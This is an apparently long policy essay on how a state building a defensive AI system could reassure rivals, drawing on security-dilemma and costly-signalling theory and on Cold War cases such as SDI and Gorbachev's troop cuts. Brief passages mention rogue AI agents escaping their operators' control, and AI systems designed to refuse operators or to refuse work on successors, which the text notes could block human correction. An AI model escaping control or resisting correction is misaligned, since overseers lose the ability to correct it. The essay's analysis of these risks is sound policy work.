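# How a Defensive AI Buildup Could Be Made Credible to Rivals

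## Why rivals may fear an AI system built for defence

A stabilization system is a set of AI systems meant to keep the world secure by detecting and stopping dangerous AI, attacks and accidents. Part of it would find and repair software flaws before anyone could exploit them. Part would watch computer networks for rogue AI agents, which are programs that plan and act on their own and have escaped their operators' control. The system would also track large concentrations of compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. And it would have to block attacks as they came, whether over a network or in physical form, such as an engineered virus.

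In a defensive AI buildup, a state or group of states builds an AI system and declares that it is only for protection. The sender is the builder, and the rival is the side that must decide whether to believe the declaration. The rival may have good reason to be afraid even if the sender is entirely honest.

The researcher K. Eric Drexler gave one of the fuller statements of the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that advanced AI could arrive as a widening range of services, each doing a bounded task, and that some of these could provide security. In Drexler's proposal, AI systems on a "red team" invent attacks and others on a "blue team" design defences, in simulations that favour the attacker's methods but give the defender far larger resources. The defences that survive go into service before they are needed. Surveillance then sets an upper limit on what untrusted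 actors could physically do, and security measures forestall the remaining threats. Drexler thought that a world prepared this way could coexist with superintelligent agents, AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, even if they did not share its values. In a 2018 talk with the same title, Drexler said that security systems could someday be both benign and effective, "and therefore stabilizing".

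An AI system built for defence may be benign only to the state that controls it. Drexler's report assumes that AI services are impartial and openly sets aside the question of how people would perceive them. *Drexler on AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supposes that the United States makes an advance in chips and classifies it. Other countries might get the software but still lack the machines to run it, so one state would control the services.

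### The security dilemma and Jervis's two questions

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. In the standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used the British navy as an illustration. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but whatever its intentions, a fleet of that size was bound to threaten any state with a coast to raid, trade to cut or colonies to isolate.

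Jervis then asked when the security dilemma is severe and when it hardly matters, and found that much depends on two questions. The first is whether defence has the advantage over attack. This depends partly on how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar of the other side's offensive forces, and partly on whether striking first brings an advantage. The second is whether an observer can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. If so, a state that wants only safety can buy arms that frighten nobody, and an aggressor reveals its aims by what it buys. Together, the answers give four possible worlds.

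| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive forces look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma persists, but a state gains more safety than it takes from others |
| **Defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; offensive arms give warning | Doubly stable |

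Whether AI favours attackers or defenders is an open question. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. A virus spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and the software that runs power grids and waterworks can go unpatched for years. Drexler argues that a defender with enough AI and time to prepare could reverse this advantage, but nobody has yet tested this.

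Rivals may also struggle to tell defensive AI from offensive AI, as penetration testing shows. This means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out that an AI system that automates this helps defenders fix weaknesses and attackers exploit them. Suppose a country uses such a system to test the control software of its own power grid. The system finds a flaw, confirms it by breaking in, and writes a patch, which the country installs. If a rival's grid runs the same software, the country now also has a working means of attacking it until the rival finds and fixes the flaw. From outside, the rival can see only that the country has become very good at finding flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more generally that work on AI defences may also speed up offence.

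Some parts of a stabilization system are less suspect than others. Jervis counted warning systems as purely defensive, and monitoring compute is close to a warning system, though a detailed map of the rival's data centres would also serve as a list of targets. He also quoted Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, who told an interwar disarmament conference that some things were clearly offensive or clearly defensive even if no fine line separated the two. Developers can test how far they can separate attacking skill from defending skill in a current model. In a later essay, *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler grants that under deep uncertainty "peace through strength" becomes indistinguishable from a bid for offensive superiority, but argues that AI could design tightly constrained weapons, and ways to check them, that would move the world from Jervis's most dangerous case to his most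 stable one. He bases this on a broad claim about what abundant AI resources could achieve, and a wary rival would want to see the actual designs.

### What exactly the rival fears

The most direct fear is that the state that builds the system will use it to attack. Stopping intrusions everywhere requires a great deal of knowledge about how to intrude. Hendrycks and colleagues list a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a state's critical infrastructure among the "superweapons" that advanced AI might make possible.

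Even if the system could not harm anyone, rivals would also fear that it could protect its owner from retaliation, leaving the owner free to attack by other means. As Jervis put it, criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests. In nuclear strategy, defences around cities count as offensive because each side's safety depends on being able to destroy the other's cities in reply to an attack.

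*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the logic of nuclear deterrence in a short formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the victim's arsenal before it can reply, D the damage the reply would do, I the fixed cost of acting, and V the value of success to the attacker. Striking breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize must be worth at least

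V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

In a purely illustrative case where the chance of success is even, D is 100 and I is 1, an attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 102. Giving the attacker a shield that stops nine tenths of the retaliation lowers D to 10 and the threshold to 12, even though the shield itself harms nobody.

How much of this carries over to AI depends on whether AI could blunt a nuclear arsenal. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence could plausibly do so, a nuclear-armed rival would be rational to see the project as a threat to its existence. The rival could not repair its deterrent quickly, either. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, whose construction began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in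 ASI Deterrence*, doubts that even an early superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power completely, because governments can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every launcher might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. That forecast seems right for the near term, but it may not reassure the rival much, since the rival has to plan for the possibility that it is wrong.

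Rivals may also fear that the sender's aims will change. Jervis observed that decision makers, however committed to the existing order, "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". This worry is common between states of similar strength, but it becomes acute when one of them might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. International pressure normally holds a state to its word, and a state with that advantage no longer feels any. Delaney therefore finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. He suggests that it could write into the rules governing its AI models that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a model without that rule, but he doubts it would accept such a constraint.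 He also notes that a state able to crush a rival might still decide that doing so was not worth it. That gives a rival some reason for hope, but not enough to base its national security on.

The closest precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile shield programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. It was meant to intercept incoming nuclear missiles, partly from space. Reagan offered to share it, but Moscow still saw it as a threat. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI*, a secret paper of November 1987, Soviet leaders had little confidence that they could compete in space-based defences for at least a decade, and they argued that if a treaty cut their missiles while SDI went ahead, they would be open to a first strike. Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, claimed that with 6,000 warheads on each side, an effective American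 shield became possible in theory. Soviet negotiators also feared a sudden deployment, and recalled that the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with prototype bombs. These are American analysts' interpretations of Soviet motives, though the analysts said they had allowed for propaganda. An impermeable shield proved unfeasible, so the Soviets were alarmed by what SDI might become. An AI system might give rivals more cause for alarm, because software can be deployed without rockets.

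### Racing, sabotage and preventive action

Moscow hedged against SDI by keeping large numbers of offensive missiles, and racing of this kind is the mildest of the likely responses. With AI, the rival would try to build its own system first, or at least not much later. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches human-level AI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That expectation is enough to create the danger even if it is wrong.

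A rival that expects to lose the race may turn to preventive action, using sabotage or attack to stop a competitor before it becomes too strong to resist. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and they expect the same reasoning to apply to AI. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, its rivals are at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, the rivals have a motive to disable the project, and they have the means. They can begin with espionage, then escalate to covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and, as a last resort, missiles. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and still leave the site vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Since every government can foresee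 this, none should dare to try to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

This argument is awkward for the builder of a stabilization system, which must withstand attack to protect the world, while MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) even argue that a state confirms its belligerent intentions if it hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency. But an honest builder might harden its system for purely defensive reasons.

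Whether MAIM would work is much disputed. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether one country could pull far ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage adds little reason to stop. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that once AI systems do AI research by themselves, the decisive phase could last only days or weeks, too short for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, and that the critics are mostly describing dangers of the race that exist with or without MAIM.

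Delaney estimates the risk with the United States as the builder and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if America alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that America would then back down. Together, these give deterrence roughly a 25% chance of working as its advocates describe. A country trying to reassure its rival should probably focus on the first two figures, which imply about a 42% chance of serious sabotage, with the worst outcomes occurring if neither side backs down. These are one analyst's judgements and others would differ, but even a much lower risk would be worth considerable effort to reduce.

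Some of that effort can go into making AI infrastructure and societies better able to withstand attacks, so that falling behind for a while is less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller favour this, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines it with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The rest has to go into changing what the rival believes. Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody raced and races only because it thinks the others will. If they are right, convincing a state that the others won't race could be enough to stop it from racing.

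### Reassurance and arms control

Reassurance is action meant to make a rival believe that the sender does not intend to attack or coerce it. Words alone reassure weakly, because an aggressor can say the same words. A costly signal is more convincing because it is an act that a state with other intentions would find too expensive or risky. There is a formal theory of when such signals work. Jervis gives an example from the Cold War. American forces that hunted Russian submarines to protect shipping might also threaten the submarines that carried Russia's nuclear missiles. The United States could have given up some of its ability to protect shipping to show that it was not after the missiles, which a government planning a first strike would have been very reluctant to do.

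Confidence-building measures are agreed practices, such as notification or observation, that make military activity more predictable without necessarily limiting forces. The Open Skies Treaty, for instance, let states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory but did not limit their weapons. Arms control, such as the ABM Treaty, limits the weapons themselves. It can reassure governments, but it can also work while they still distrust each other, because it restricts what they are able to do. The CIA paper judged that before carrying out any missile cuts, Moscow would want a clear and public American commitment on what SDI work was permitted, and an agreed way of overseeing the limits.

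## Deciding what the rival must believe and which signals can show it

Before a sender can reassure its rival, it has to decide which belief to change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival that fears this believes that a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, that the sender is on course to gain one, and that the sender would want to use it against the rival. Doubt about any of these beliefs makes an attack on the sender less attractive. If the rival expects the advantage to be temporary, the sender's restraint has to last only until the rival catches up.

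The rival needs separate evidence about the sender's capabilities and its intentions. If inspectors confirm that a stabilization system cannot design weapons, the rival learns something about the sender's capabilities but very little about its intentions. If the sender puts the system under officials with a long record of caution, the rival learns something about its intentions, at least while those officials stay.

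The rival may also care much more about some issues than others. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives the example of China's push for control of the South China Sea, which could be motivated by natural resources, regional military power, sea trade or national identity. The United States has far more reason to worry about some of these motives than others, and a hostile state will claim the harmless one, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it said it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. Similarly, a promise to keep AI away from nuclear weapons may do little to reassure a rival that mainly worries about its power grid.

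### Would a hostile sender do the same?

Once the sender has decided what the rival must believe, it can test each possible signal by asking whether a sender with the intentions the rival fears would be just as likely to send it. If so, the rival learns nothing about the sender's intentions from that signal.

Private diplomatic assurances usually fail this test. Game theorists call them cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice from the sender. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies a similar test to AI companies called "fakeability", which is how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to stand for. Patell and Guest note that regular diplomacy can still point out shared interests, prepare for stronger commitments and help the sender find out whether the rival believes it.

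A signal's credibility depends on how much sending it would hurt a hostile state. Ideally it wouldn't hurt an honest state at all, but Yoder argues that this is rare in reassurance. A state that cuts its forces to calm one rival also becomes more vulnerable to others, however peaceful it is. Honest states may therefore send only weak signals, which hostile states can easily copy. Threats are easier to make credible, because a state that arms itself to show resolve can also use the arms.

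### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make a signal costly. It can tie its hands, so that it bears a cost only if it later breaks its promise. The usual example is a public pledge that the government would be embarrassed to break. Or it can sink costs, taking on a cost now that it cannot recover whatever it does later.

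Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that costly signals differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the amount depends on the sender's later conduct. Combining these differences gives four types of signal, two of which the literature had not separately named.

| | Same cost whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
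| **Sender pays now** | Sunk cost: money spent on building a base | Reducible cost: a deposit that the sender recovers only if it keeps its promise |
| **Sender pays later** | Installment cost: years of upkeep for the base | Tying hands: a penalty for breaking a public pledge |

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. A foreign military base has a sunk construction cost and a maintenance cost paid in installments. Quek's examples of reducible costs concern threats. A government that builds bomb shelters pays at once and recovers some of the value if it goes to war, because fewer of its citizens die. To reassure a rival, a government instead has to spend money that it recovers by staying peaceful.

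Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatened war over territory, learned that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 out of 10, and rated how likely the country was to carry it out. Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made the threat more believable only when the cost was high, while reducible costs did so even when it was low. This favours deposits, but only weakly, because the participants were members of the public judging an imaginary threat, and a government judging a rival's promise has much more at stake.

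*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts AI policies in the same way. It counts public commitments to test models as tying hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, long-term accounting for the chips in data centres as installment costs, and research into more interpretable models as a reducible cost. These policies may show that a government takes safety seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that it does not want to dominate anyone, since a government that wanted to dominate others would also want models it had tested and understood.

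The four kinds of cost work in two ways, as signals and as commitments, which Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, says scholars often confused before Fearon. A sunk cost is only a signal. It can show what the sender wants, but it doesn't change the sender's later choices. Tying hands is a commitment, which changes what the sender will find worthwhile to do. A commitment can reassure even a rival that still believes the sender's motives are hostile.

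### Making the feared action impossible

A foreclosure guarantee goes further than any penalty for the feared action, because it makes that action impossible or very difficult. The idea has roots in the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their hands, even to the point where they could not act otherwise (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

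Patell and Guest, who coined the term, describe two forms a guarantee could take for AI. The sender could build systems without the abilities that would give it a decisive advantage, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them for domination, even when their operator asks. Active shields, weapons that cannot be used to strike first, would apply the same idea to military hardware.

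A guarantee of this kind would let the rival judge facts instead of the sender's character, but some of these facts are hard to establish. The rival would need to know that the AI systems it can see have the promised limits, and that the sender has no other powerful systems hidden. Developers also cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Even if they could, an obedient and harmless research system might help invent a technology that its owner could use for conquest without further help from AI, or help build a successor that lacked the limits. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee, but they warn that this might also stop people from correcting a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

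### Why sunk costs fail in Patell and Guest's game

Patell and Guest adapted Fearon's model to a game between a rival and a sender that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Chance makes the sender either restrained or aggressive. The sender knows which it is, but the rival knows only the odds. The sender then chooses how large a signal to send, and the rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game. If the rival doesn't attack, the sender gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

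Each side gets zero from peace and loses *c* in a preventive war. If the sender exploits its advantage, the rival loses *L*. This is more than *c*, so a rival certain of exploitation would rather fight first. An aggressive sender gains *G* from exploitation, while a restrained sender gains nothing. For example, *c* could be 30, *L* 100 and *G* 50.

A sunk cost reliably signals restraint only if a restrained sender would pay it and an aggressive one would not. A restrained sender pays only to avoid a war, so it will pay at most *c*, or 30. An aggressive sender also avoids the war and then collects its gain, so it will pay up to *G* + *c*, or 80. An aggressive sender would therefore pay any cost that a restrained one would, and only an aggressive sender would pay a cost between 30 and 80. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the sender pays them whether or not it exploits its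 advantage.

A sender that ties its hands incurs a penalty *m* only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive sender gets *G* − *m* if it breaks the promise and zero if it keeps it, so it keeps the promise only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. With a penalty of 40, it would promise restraint, wait for its advantage and then break its word for a net gain of 10. With a penalty of 50 or more, both kinds of sender make the promise and keep it. The rival still cannot tell which kind it faces, but it can rely on the promise either way.

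A penalty can also reveal the sender's type, but only if an aggressive sender would rather fight at once than hold a decisive lead without using it. That preference would be unusual, though a sender might have it if it greatly feared that the rival would catch up. The penalty would then have to be at least *G* + *c*, or 80, to stop such a sender from making a false promise.

It is hard to see where such a large penalty would come from. Political scientists usually point to audience costs, the damage a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment. But voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if their country gains from it, and a state with a decisive advantage has less to fear from foreign opinion. Yoder reports that experiments have found audience costs to be weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey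 experiment with more encouraging results, but still doubt that reputation alone would be enough.

A deposit also has to be worth at least *G* to restrain an aggressive sender. The sender might, for example, place some of its compute in escrow with a third party. The advantage of a deposit is that the sender would suffer a material loss whether or not anyone was angry. It is unclear whether any deposit could be worth as much as world domination.

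### Why costly signals can work in Kydd's game

The political scientist Andrew Kydd reached a much more optimistic conclusion. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he showed that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He developed the theory in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), and Yoder and Haynes later tested its main model in a laboratory in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020).

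In this model, two states choose twice whether to cooperate, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second. Neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile. If both cooperate, a benign state gets 2 and a hostile state gets 1. If only one cooperates, it loses 1, while the other gets 2 if it is hostile and 1 if it is benign. If neither cooperates, both get 0. In the first round, these payoffs are multiplied by a number *s*, which sets how much is at stake.

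Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. A hostile state might cooperate in the first round to win trust and then cheat in the second. Cooperating in the first round leaves it worse off by *s*, whatever its partner does. In return, it has a one-in-three chance of gaining 2 by cheating a benign partner, an average gain of two thirds. It therefore won't pretend to be benign if *s* is above two thirds.

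A benign state risks less by cooperating. It loses *s* if its partner is hostile but gains *s* if its partner is benign, so at these odds it loses a third of *s* on average. It also expects to gain two thirds from later cooperation, so it will take the risk as long as *s* is below 2. When *s* is between two thirds and 2, only benign states cooperate in the first round, so they can recognise each other.

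If the stakes are below this range, hostile states sometimes cooperate to appear benign, and if they are above it, even benign states don't dare to cooperate. When two states already trust each other a good deal, both hostile and benign states may cooperate in a low-stakes first round, so neither side learns anything from it. Kydd showed that a suitable range always exists, however deep the distrust, but it can be very narrow. If each state gives the other only a one-in-ten chance of being benign, the stakes have to be between 0.20 and 0.25.

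Kydd's signals work because a hostile state that cooperates gives up the profit it could have made by cheating its partner at once. In Patell and Guest's game, an aggressive sender has nothing to take until its advantage arrives, so it gives up no more by behaving well than a restrained sender does. It also expects that the rival will be unable to defend the prize. Patell and Guest trace the failure of sunk costs as signals to this assumption that a decisive advantage makes conflict practically free of risk. A sender should therefore reassure its rival early, while its lead is still limited, by giving up things that a would-be aggressor would want to keep. Mikhail Gorbachev's military concessions in the 1980s are the best-known attempt.

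Even where the theory says that signals should work, people may not believe them. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money. Cooperative signals were better evidence of benign intent when the stakes were higher, as benign players sent fewer than 60% of them at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often when the first-round stakes were moderate, but even under the best conditions they cooperated in the second round only about 54% of the time, where the theory predicted 100%. With low initial trust and moderate stakes, they failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time.

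Some players were too pessimistic. When a benign player should have cooperated, those who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Governments have more time and expertise than students, but they have more to lose, and a sender would be unwise to assume that its rival will draw the conclusion the mathematics supports.

### When power and intentions change

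The prospect of a decisive advantage makes every signal harder to believe, because the rival must predict how the sender would behave once it is much stronger and possibly has different leaders. Patell and Guest divide this into a power shift problem and a type shift problem.

The power shift problem is that a sender's present conduct and sacrifices may mean little once it is far stronger. A weak state has to behave well whatever it wants. Yoder argues that American observers could not settle what China intended in the early 2000s because a hostile China would also have cooperated, to avoid opposition while its economy grew. Sacrifices can also lose their significance. If advanced AI made the sender many times richer, a deposit that looks enormous today could become trivial.

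Yoder describes a partial remedy, in which the rival takes some limited precautions however well the sender behaves. A hostile sender then gains less from pretending to be friendly, because it will meet some opposition anyway, so good behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. A sender that wants to be believed may therefore have to accept some precautions against it.

The type shift problem, a sharper form of Jervis's worry about successors, is that a peaceful sender may turn aggressive as domination comes within reach. Patell and Guest calculate how much of this risk a rival can tolerate. Suppose the sender is certainly restrained today but has a probability *p* of turning aggressive by the time it gains its advantage, and that nothing would then hold it back. The rival expects to lose *pL* if it waits and loses *c* if it attacks, so it waits only if *p* is no more than *c*/*L*,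 which is 30% with the numbers used here. Continuing diplomacy can give the rival fresh evidence as governments change, but it cannot show how a future government would behave with unprecedented power.

### How much reassurance is enough

The same threshold shows how much a single imperfect signal can achieve. A rival that would lose 100 from exploitation and 30 from preventive action should act when it puts the chance that the sender is hostile above 30%. Suppose it starts at 40%, and so is ready to act, but then sees a signal that 90% of peaceful senders and 50% of hostile ones would send.

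Of 100 such senders, 60 are peaceful and 40 are hostile. If 54 of the peaceful senders and 20 of the hostile ones send the signal, then 20 of the 74 who send it are hostile. When the rival sees the signal, its estimate that the sender is hostile falls from 40% to about 27%, low enough for it to hold back. If 90% of the hostile senders had sent the signal, the same share as among the peaceful ones, the estimate would have stayed at 40%.

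In this example, the signal prevents a war even when half of the hostile senders copy it, and it would work as long as no more than about 58% did. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) finds a similar result in a more elaborate model, where hostile states copy costly reassurance some of the time and receivers stay nearly indifferent.

Staying silent also makes a sender look more hostile. Of the 26 senders that do not give the signal, 20 are hostile, so silence raises the rival's estimate of the probability that the sender is hostile to about 77%. Once a rival expects a particular gesture, a peaceful sender that omits it for an innocent reason, such as a budget dispute, could cause serious alarm.

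The result depends heavily on the rival's starting estimate. If it had begun at 60%, the same signal would have lowered its estimate only to about 45%, and it would still have acted. Even at 27%, the margin is thin, because a chance of more than about 4% that a peaceful sender would later turn hostile would push the total risk back above 30%. A sender that wants a safer margin can add signals that are harder for a hostile sender to give than for a peaceful one.

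The sender can also try to change the rival's other beliefs. Suppose the rival still sees a 40% chance that the sender is hostile, but only a 70% chance that the sender will gain a decisive advantage. It then puts the chance of exploitation at 28%, and has reason to wait even though its view of the sender's intentions has not changed. Patell and Guest reach the same general conclusion, that it is very hard to reassure a rival that is sure the sender will become dominant and has bad intentions, and considerably easier to reassure one that is unsure of either.

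### Judging whether a past measure worked

Nobody can run these calculations on real governments, because even the governments don't know what probabilities they assign. The Cold War record is the best substitute, but it needs careful reading, because a measure may have looked generous, cost a great deal and won public praise without changing anything the rival believed.

The most direct evidence is a change in the rival's private assessments, as recorded in minutes, intelligence reports and leaders' conversations. Quek gives an example involving a threat. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received this report just before he decided to write his 26 October letter proposing a peaceful settlement. Historians can therefore trace the signal from the American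 order to Khrushchev, although other alarming reports reached him at the same time. A claim that some measure reassured Moscow or Washington should rest on similar evidence.

Changes in the rival's conduct can also show that it feels safer. It might cancel a weapon, lower the alert level of its forces or drop a plan to strike first. Conduct alone can mislead, since a government may cut its forces to save money. But a rival that privately says it feels safer and keeps arming as before has not been reassured enough.

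A crisis is the hardest test of the measure, because preventive action is most tempting when tension is high. A measure that both sides follow in quiet years but abandon at the first confrontation offers little protection. If they keep following it when they have strong reasons to stop, it probably has some value to them beyond good publicity.

Even if a measure passes all of these tests, it may not be the reason relations later improve. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, warns that the effect of a costly signal is nearly always mixed up with the effects of other events. This is a particular problem for formal agreements, because states often sign them when relations are already improving. If two rivals agree to inspections and then have ten years of peace, the inspections may have caused the peace, or a new leader may have caused both the agreement and the peace.

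The order of events in private records can help separate these explanations, for instance by showing whether the rival's fears eased before or after the agreement. Measures that states adopted while relations were bad, or kept when relations got worse, are better evidence than measures adopted during a thaw. But the nuclear age has had only a few great-power rivalries, so some doubt will always remain.

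Continued suspicion also does not always mean that a measure has failed. Kydd concludes that Cold War suspicion was mostly well founded, since the Soviet Union did not deserve trust. A good measure should help a rival tell an honest sender from a hostile one, so a hostile state's refusal to take part can be a sign that the measure is working.

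## Taking costly steps without waiting for an agreement

A government can act alone much faster than it can negotiate. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) found that states often take unilateral steps when a problem is urgent or when they distrust each other too much to cooperate. But when a state acts alone, its rival has promised nothing in return, usually has no agreed way to check what the state does, and knows that the state can change its mind.

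A sender should first consider how much a step would reduce its own power to attack. Spending ten billion dollars on AI safety research would be expensive but would leave that power intact. Disbanding a unit that breaks into foreign networks and reassigning its staff to repair software at home might cost almost nothing, yet it would leave the sender less able to attack. The sender should also consider how long the step would take to reverse, since that is roughly how much warning the rival would get. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union tried one step that it could reverse in weeks and another that would have taken far longer.

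### The test moratorium of 1985 to 1987

In July 1985, Gorbachev wrote to President Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, and would extend the halt past the end of the year if the United States stopped too. He extended the moratorium several times, but the United States never joined it and carried out more than 20 tests while it lasted.

American officials had several reasons to doubt the Soviet moratorium. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had begun a similar one in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Some officials also believed that Moscow had rushed through an unusually large number of tests before the new one, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests". The United States was developing new nuclear weapons while Soviet modernisation had slowed, so a joint halt would have held back the Americans more.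 The announcement also looked like a publicity exercise, because Gorbachev made it public a day after writing to Reagan.

Soviet records partly confirm these suspicions. In a secret paper from December 1986, Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), senior Soviet officials proposed to resume testing. They wanted to keep the number of tests near its earlier level to preserve the moratorium's political benefits, and they timed the announcement to suit Western news coverage. But they also warned that further abstention might harm Soviet security, so the halt was probably a sacrifice as well as good publicity. FBIS (1986), which monitored foreign media for the US government, had judged in August 1986 that Gorbachev was mainly addressing Reagan's Western critics, but was also making unusual efforts to justify the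 halt to his own public.

The moratorium was easy to reverse. Moscow declared it over on 5 February 1987, after an American test, and resumed testing three weeks later. By September it had carried out 16 tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. Bidgood and Revill still credit the moratorium with helping to revive talks on testing, which led to a joint experiment in measuring explosions in 1988 and the ratification of two older treaties in 1990. The moratorium seems to have changed what the two governments discussed more than what Washington believed.

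### The troop cuts of December 1988

Gorbachev's next large offer, in January 1986, was to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. According to a Soviet general quoted in National Security Archive (2016), Marshal Akhromeyev, whose staff helped draft the plan, thought that if the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons. Western governments relied on nuclear weapons to offset that advantage, so they had good reason to be wary.

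In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would reduce its conventional advantage. It would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, and remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from its forces in Europe. It would disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from those countries. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have most wanted to keep these forces.

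*Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) includes documents that show how little American intelligence expected the Soviet cut. An estimate from the previous month predicted that Moscow would prefer to trade cuts with NATO. It allowed for a token withdrawal, perhaps from Hungary, but warned that the Soviets might reorganise their forces to improve their fighting strength and call it a reduction. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of Soviet analysis, was testifying to a Senate committee when the news arrived. He admitted that if his office had predicted, a week earlier, a cut of 500,000, people would have called it crazy. His office had struggled to get people to consider a cut of even 50,000 or 60,000.

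Gorbachev's surprise announcement did not immediately win American trust. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* pointed out that Moscow was running short of recruits anyway, that its forces would still be more than twice the size of America's, and that the men it dismissed might come from construction brigades. Brent Scowcroft, the incoming national security adviser, thought the speech was largely rhetorical and opposed an early summit. By April 1989 the intelligence agencies were openly divided. Some analysts thought Gorbachev wanted a breathing space and saw a serious risk that Moscow would become combative again once its economy recovered, while others saw a lasting change in Soviet aims. The agencies' views had shifted since November, but not enough to change policy quickly, and Gorbachev did not meet President Bush again until December 1989.

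### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

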